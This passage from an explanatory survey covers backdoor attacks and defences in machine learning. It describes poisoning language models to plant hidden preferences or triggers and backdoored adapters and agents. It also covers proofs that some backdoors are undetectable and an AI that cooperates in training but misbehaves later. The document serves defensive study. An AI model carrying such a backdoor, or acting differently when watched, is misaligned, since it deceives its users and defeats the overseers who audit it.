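The share of poisoned examples mattered more here than their number. A set of 5,000 examples with 2,000 poisoned worked about as well as one of 10,000 with 4,000 poisoned. Souly and colleagues, by contrast, found that the number of poisoned examples needed was nearly constant. Dependence on the share makes the attack less useful to someone who can slip only a few examples into a large collection. The greater risk is a supplier who provides a whole fine-tuning data set.

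The attack in the table makes the model show its preference without any trigger, so it is not a backdoor. Draganov and colleagues also made a version with a trigger, in which mentioning Reagan made models favour Catholicism. They poisoned half of the 50,000 training examples. This version survived both the informed language model and rewording, the two defences for which the paper reports results.

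### Checking a downloaded model or adapter

Someone who downloads a text classifier can search for trigger words with detectors such as PICCOLO, with the uneven results described earlier. For a model that writes free text, the usual alternative is to audit the model by asking it questions and looking for odd answers. Draganov and colleagues asked models directly about their preferences and used another language model to judge whether something was "off". The judge flagged the models with the permanent preference in every test, but it also flagged a clean model in 30% of tests. The same questions worked much less well on the models with a trigger, because those models mostly behave normally unless the auditor mentions Reagan. Petri, an automated auditing tool, barely distinguished either kind of poisoned model from the clean one.

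Many users download only an adapter, a small file of extra weights that changes how a larger model behaves. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* that an attacker can share a backdoored adapter without controlling anyone else's training. Checking the original model wouldn't reveal this backdoor, so a defender has to test the model and adapter together. They also paired attacks with defences from different stages of fine-tuning, and found that a defence for one stage rarely worked against attacks from another.

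When the model is an agent, the defender can also check its actions. The backdoor that Hu and colleagues studied does no harm until the computer runs the agent's command, whatever the trigger looks like. They recommend limiting what an agent can do, running it in an isolated environment and asking a person to approve risky actions. These measures don't require anyone to find the trigger or the poisoned text, but they work less well when the harmful output is hard to recognise, such as a subtle security hole in a long piece of code.

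## Could a backdoor be undetectable in principle?

When a detector misses a backdoor, a better detector might still find it. Theorists have asked whether a better one must exist, and it might not for two reasons. A poisoned data set could be identical to one that an honest person might have collected, leaving no evidence to find. Or the evidence could exist but take more computing power to find than anyone will ever have.

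### A trigger that is also a feature

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cats in ImageNet and left the labels unchanged. A classifier trained on these pictures was more likely to predict "cat" when a picture of something else contained a hat.

Now suppose that nobody tampered with the data, and the cat pictures came from a website whose users like to dress up their pets. The files could be identical to those in the attack. A filter that examines only the files must give the same result in both cases, so it either misses the attack or flags a clean data set.

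An attacker can also use a natural backdoor, which needs no change to the training data. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ImageNet model label it "tennis ball", and adding antlers makes CIFAR-10 models more likely to label a picture "deer".

These examples don't show that every trigger is undetectable. A truck labelled "bird" is suspicious to anyone who knows what trucks look like, but that knowledge is an assumption about clean data. Every filter needs some such assumption, and an attacker can try to violate it. For example, incompatibility clustering assumes that training on poisoned examples doesn't help a model classify clean ones. A correctly labelled image of a cat in a hat violates this assumption, because it still helps the model recognise cats.

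### Finding the strongest feature

The same paper proposes an assumption that is harder to violate, which is that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. Let g(k) be the model's average margin (the labelled class's lead) on pictures with a certain feature, after training on exactly k other pictures that have it. The feature's strength is the effect of one more such picture:

$$s(k) = g(k+1) - g(k)$$

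For a white square labelled "bird", g(0) is low because a model trained without the square still classifies a truck with the square on it as a truck. If the attack works, g is high once all the poisoned images are in the training set, so it must rise steeply somewhere in between. Adding another picture with some sky in it has much less effect.

To measure strength, the researchers trained 100,000 models on random halves of CIFAR-10 for each experiment. They then approximated a model's output on any image as a sum of weights, one for each training image present. Poisoned images should raise each other's outputs, so the filter looks for the group of images that support each other most. Let p be the number of poisoned images, n the size of the training set, η the error of the approximation and C a constant. The paper proves that the poisoned images are the single best group if the trigger's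 strength exceeds that of every other equally common feature by more than

$$2pC\,\eta^{1/2}\,n^{1/4}$$

The guarantee doesn't quite cover the researchers' filter. Finding the best group exactly is too slow, and a defender doesn't know p, so the researchers ran an approximate search 1,000 times for each of several group sizes and usually removed the 10% of images that scored highest.

The table shows how many triggered CIFAR-10 images a retrained model still classified correctly, so a low figure means that the attack works.

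| Attack | No defence | Spectral Signatures | SPECTRE | Incompatibility clustering | Strongest feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False labels, 1.5% poisoned | 19.90% | 30.99% | 20.17% | 86.15% | 85.06% |
| Correct labels, distorted images, 5% | 41.89% | 85.60% | 51.18% | 86.11% | 84.79% |
| Correct labels, undistorted images, 10% | 52.08% | 71.93% | 52.27% | 71.27% | 84.66% |

Across all eight attacks tested, the new filter kept this figure between 83.1% and 85.1%. Accuracy on ordinary images fell from about 87% to between 83% and 85%.

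The assumption failed at first in one experiment, where 5% of the images had false labels. A random half of that data already contained so much poison that one more poisoned image made no difference, so the trigger's measured strength was almost zero. Training on random 30% samples instead fixed the problem, but a real defender wouldn't know which sample size to use.

The paper argues that if some other feature is stronger than the trigger, that feature would make a better trigger, so there is no reason for a defence to single out the planted one. But the model's owner does have a reason to single it out, because the attacker plans to use it, while a strong link between tennis balls and the label "tennis ball" is mostly useful.

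### Limiting the damage by voting

A certified defence proves that a certain amount of poison can't change the model's answer, without looking for the poison. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each part and combines the models' predictions by vote.

An inserted image lands in one part, so it can change only one model's vote. At worst, that model switches from the winning class to the runner-up, which reduces the winner's lead by two. If the winner has n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂, then r inserted images can't change the result as long as

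$$n_1 - n_2 > 2r$$

Suppose 15 models classify an image of a truck with a white square, and 10 vote "truck", 4 "bird" and 1 "ship". Two poisoned images could switch two votes from "truck" to "bird", leaving "truck" ahead by 8 to 6, but three could produce a tie, so the certificate covers two. Altering an existing image counts as a deletion and an insertion, which can affect two models, so the same certificate covers only one altered image.

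The certificate does not depend on the trigger or on what the poison looks like. It guarantees that the models would have given the same answer without the poison, but not that the answer is right.

On CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi used 50 models that vote on each answer, with an accuracy of about 70%. They could certify correct answers for at least half of the test images against nine inserted training images. But BadNets uses 150 poisoned images even at a 0.3% poisoning rate. A unanimous vote of the 50 models can be certified against at most 24 insertions, so certified accuracy against 150 is zero.

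Covering 150 insertions takes at least 301 models, each trained on about 166 images. Covering 500 takes 1,001 models with about 50 images each, or five per class. With 1,000 models, accuracy was only about 45%. The method does much better on handwritten digits, which a model can learn from very few examples, and certified at least half of those test images against more than 500 insertions. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* attributes the difficulty with realistic data to the many useful features that appear in only a few training examples, so most of the small models never learn them.

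### Backdoors protected by cryptography

Voting doesn't help someone who buys a finished model. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company could plant a backdoor and sell applicants a tiny change to their forms, such as different final digits in the amount requested, that guarantees approval. The paper proves that the bank may be unable to tell the backdoored model from one trained honestly.

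"Undetectable" has an exact meaning here. Let A be any test that runs in polynomial time, which means that its running time doesn't explode as the model grows. The backdoor is undetectable if

$$\big|\Pr[A\text{ flags a backdoored model}] - \Pr[A\text{ flags an honest model}]\big|$$

is negligible for every such A. A test that catches 30% of the backdoored models therefore also flags almost exactly 30% of the honest ones. The proofs cover different observers and models:

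| What the observer has | Models covered | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to queries, but no weights | Any classifier | One-way functions exist |
| All the weights and the training data | Networks with one hidden layer of random cosine units | Certain lattice problems are hard |
| All the weights and the training data | Networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU units | The planted clique problem is hard |

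A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and the hard problem is to find two points that are close together. The planted clique problem is to find a hidden group of nodes that are all connected to each other in a large random network.

The result in the top row is that no efficient observer can find an input on which the original and backdoored models differ, even with access to the weights. But someone who reads the weights might notice that the model contains extra components, which the construction is not designed to hide.

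The cosine networks close that gap for a narrow kind of model. Their hidden layer is random, and training adjusts only the last layer. The dishonest company uses the correct data and algorithm but tampers with the random numbers. The bank could check every training image and every step of the calculation and still accept a backdoored model, unless it also checked where the random numbers came from.

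Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that anyone can rewrite a network so that it gives the same answers but gradient descent never changes its weights, so fine-tuning can't repair it. But a defender who noticed that the weights weren't changing would have good reason to be suspicious.

### Do the assumptions still hold?

One-way functions can't exist if P equals NP, that is, if every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Whether P equals NP was still an open question on November 28, 2026, when *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) described what a solution would put at risk. OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis doesn't settle the question, because an algorithm can beat exponential time and still be far slower than polynomial time.

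On December 5, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Such weaknesses could rule out some ways of building the backdoor. But the theorem for observers who can only query the model holds for any one-way function, so an attacker could use a different function.

In November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that attacks certain structured lattices much faster, at least when they are extremely large. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) explains that the attack exploits the special algebraic properties that make structured lattices more efficient for cryptography. The theorem about cosine networks relies on arbitrary lattices, which need not have those properties.

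The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, reported in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that Anthropic found no better quantum attack on mainstream cryptosystems built from unstructured lattices. The group also reported that Anthropic found no better attack by ordinary computers on those built from either structured or unstructured lattices. Some of the other results strengthen the case for unstructured lattices. The assumption behind the cosine networks therefore still stood in early December 2026. The findings don't address the planted clique problem.

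### Waiting for the trigger

A bank that can't recognise a backdoored model might still recognise a triggered application when it arrives. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this possibility as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an honest function f from some class of functions.
2. Chance picks the trigger x* from that distribution.
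3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must differ from f on x*, but on no more than a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, each with probability one half, and must say which.

The defender can read the function's full description. A class is ε-defendable with confidence 1−δ if some strategy wins at least that often against every attacker. With unlimited computing power, the best possible confidence is

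$$\max\!\left(\tfrac12,\; 1-\Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\right)$$

where Θ hides a constant. Here d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every combination of yes and no answers. It measures how flexible the class is.

The winning strategy also uses a majority vote. The defender labels a small random sample with the suspect function, trains a new model on the sample and runs it on the suspicious input. The defender repeats this many times and raises the alarm if most of the new models give a different output from the suspect function on that input. A sample of about 1/(5ε) inputs has roughly an 80% chance of missing every input on which f* misbehaves.

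If the VC dimension d is 100, the proof guarantees a win rate of about 99.8% when the backdoor affects one input in a million, but nothing better than guessing when it affects one in a thousand. A network with millions of weights typically has a VC dimension in the millions or more, so the guarantee would apply only to a backdoor that affects far fewer than one input in a million.

Real defenders also have limited computing power. Christiano and colleagues prove that if a class of functions is efficiently learnable from examples, it is efficiently defendable. Defence can even be faster than learning, as they show with decision trees, which classify an input through a series of yes-or-no questions.

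Suppose the inputs are random strings of bits, each tree has at most 1,000 endpoints, and the backdoor affects at most one input in 2⁴⁰. The honest and backdoored trees disagree on x*, so they also disagree on every input that follows the same two paths. For so few inputs to do so, the two paths must contain at least 40 questions between them. The chance that a random input meets 20 or more questions in the honest tree is at most

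$$1{,}000\times 2^{-20} < 0.1\%$$

So the path in the backdoored tree almost certainly has at least 20 questions, and the defender can flag long paths. This requires examining how the tree reaches its answer, but it doesn't require training data.

For general programs, represented as circuits of polynomial size, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing, even with the full program and the triggered input. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, and so does indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling programs so that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs a scrambled one came from. Cryptographers constructed such a method in 2021 from several hardness assumptions. CIRG's statement covers only lattices, so it doesn't settle whether all of those assumptions still hold.

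The positive results require the trigger to be random. If the attacker could choose it, they could make the honest and backdoored functions swap roles, and the defender could not tell them apart. But practical attackers do choose their triggers, and a photograph with a white square in the corner is not a random draw from ordinary photographs. Christiano and colleagues mention a similar problem with the application that interests them most, an AI system that cooperates in training and misbehaves later, since the cue for its misbehaviour need not be random either.

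### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) introduces repairs that come with a proof, unlike the practical repairs described earlier. It compares them to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see them.

They start from an old trick for correcting unreliable programs. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo 100 but is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. To add 17 and 25 without asking for that sum directly, the user picks a random number, such as 60, and has the program compute 17 + 60 and 25 − 60. The answers are 77 and 65, which add up to 42 modulo 100. The chance of an error in any of the three calculations is at most 45%, so repeating the process with new random numbers and taking the most common answer almost always gives the right result.

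The same idea works for a model that predicts a number, if the true answer is close to a linear function of the input. To get a prediction for x*, the defender picks two random points on a straight line through x*, at distances a and b on the same side. The model's answers there are y₁ and y₂, and the line through them gives

$$y^* = \frac{b\,y_1-a\,y_2}{b-a}$$

If the model outputs 10 at distance 2 from x* and 14 at distance 4, extending the line back to distance 0 gives a prediction of 6 at x*. The defender repeats this with new points and takes the median. This can work even if an attacker has corrupted the model at x* and everywhere near it, because the defender queries points that look like ordinary random inputs, where an accurate model must usually be right. Averaging the model's outputs close to x*, a defence suggested in the 2022 paper, fails if the attacker has corrupted that whole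 neighbourhood.

This repair needs no labelled data, and the number of queries doesn't grow with the number of input values n. But it magnifies small errors. To guarantee an answer within δ of the ideal one, the basic method needs a model that is accurate to within δ/(20n) on most inputs. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the model's error on most inputs would have to be about 61,000 times smaller than δ. In any case, the true relationship between pixels and labels isn't close to linear.

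Goldwasser and colleagues extend the method to polynomials, but the error grows much more. They also show how to produce an entire clean model for some functions of yes-or-no inputs, including shallow decision trees. The clean model is essentially the same whichever accurate model the supplier provides, so the supplier cannot hide anything in it.

Their assumptions fit real attacks better than those of Christiano and colleagues. The attacker can choose the input, but the data and the true labels come from nature. However, the defender must know in advance what sort of function produces those labels, and nobody knows this for photographs or ordinary text.

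### From the theorems to the attacks researchers test

None of these theorems shows that Grond, DSA or SteganoBackdoor is undetectable. The evidence for those attacks is that they evaded particular tests, and some tests do catch them, as confusion training did with Grond at a high poisoning rate. The theorem about cosine networks shows that a backdoor can be undetectable by any efficient test, but only in a very simple kind of network. The 2022 paper leaves open whether this is possible with other popular training methods.

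The theorem also has little bearing on data-poisoning attacks, because it assumes an attacker who controls the random numbers used in training. Goldwasser and colleagues think that poisoning the data would probably not make a backdoor undetectable in the same way, since filters such as Spectral Signatures can find the poisoned data.

Customers who can only query a classifier through an online service have more reason to worry than people with its weights, who can at least look for the components added to create a backdoor. The theorem for query-only observers applies to any classifier, however large, so no practical amount of outside testing can rule out a backdoor.

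A buyer could also demand proof that the supplier trained the model correctly and used random numbers that the buyer provided. Producing such a proof takes considerably more computation than the training. The proof works only if the buyer knows which data and training method to specify, and many buyers hire a supplier because they lack that knowledge.
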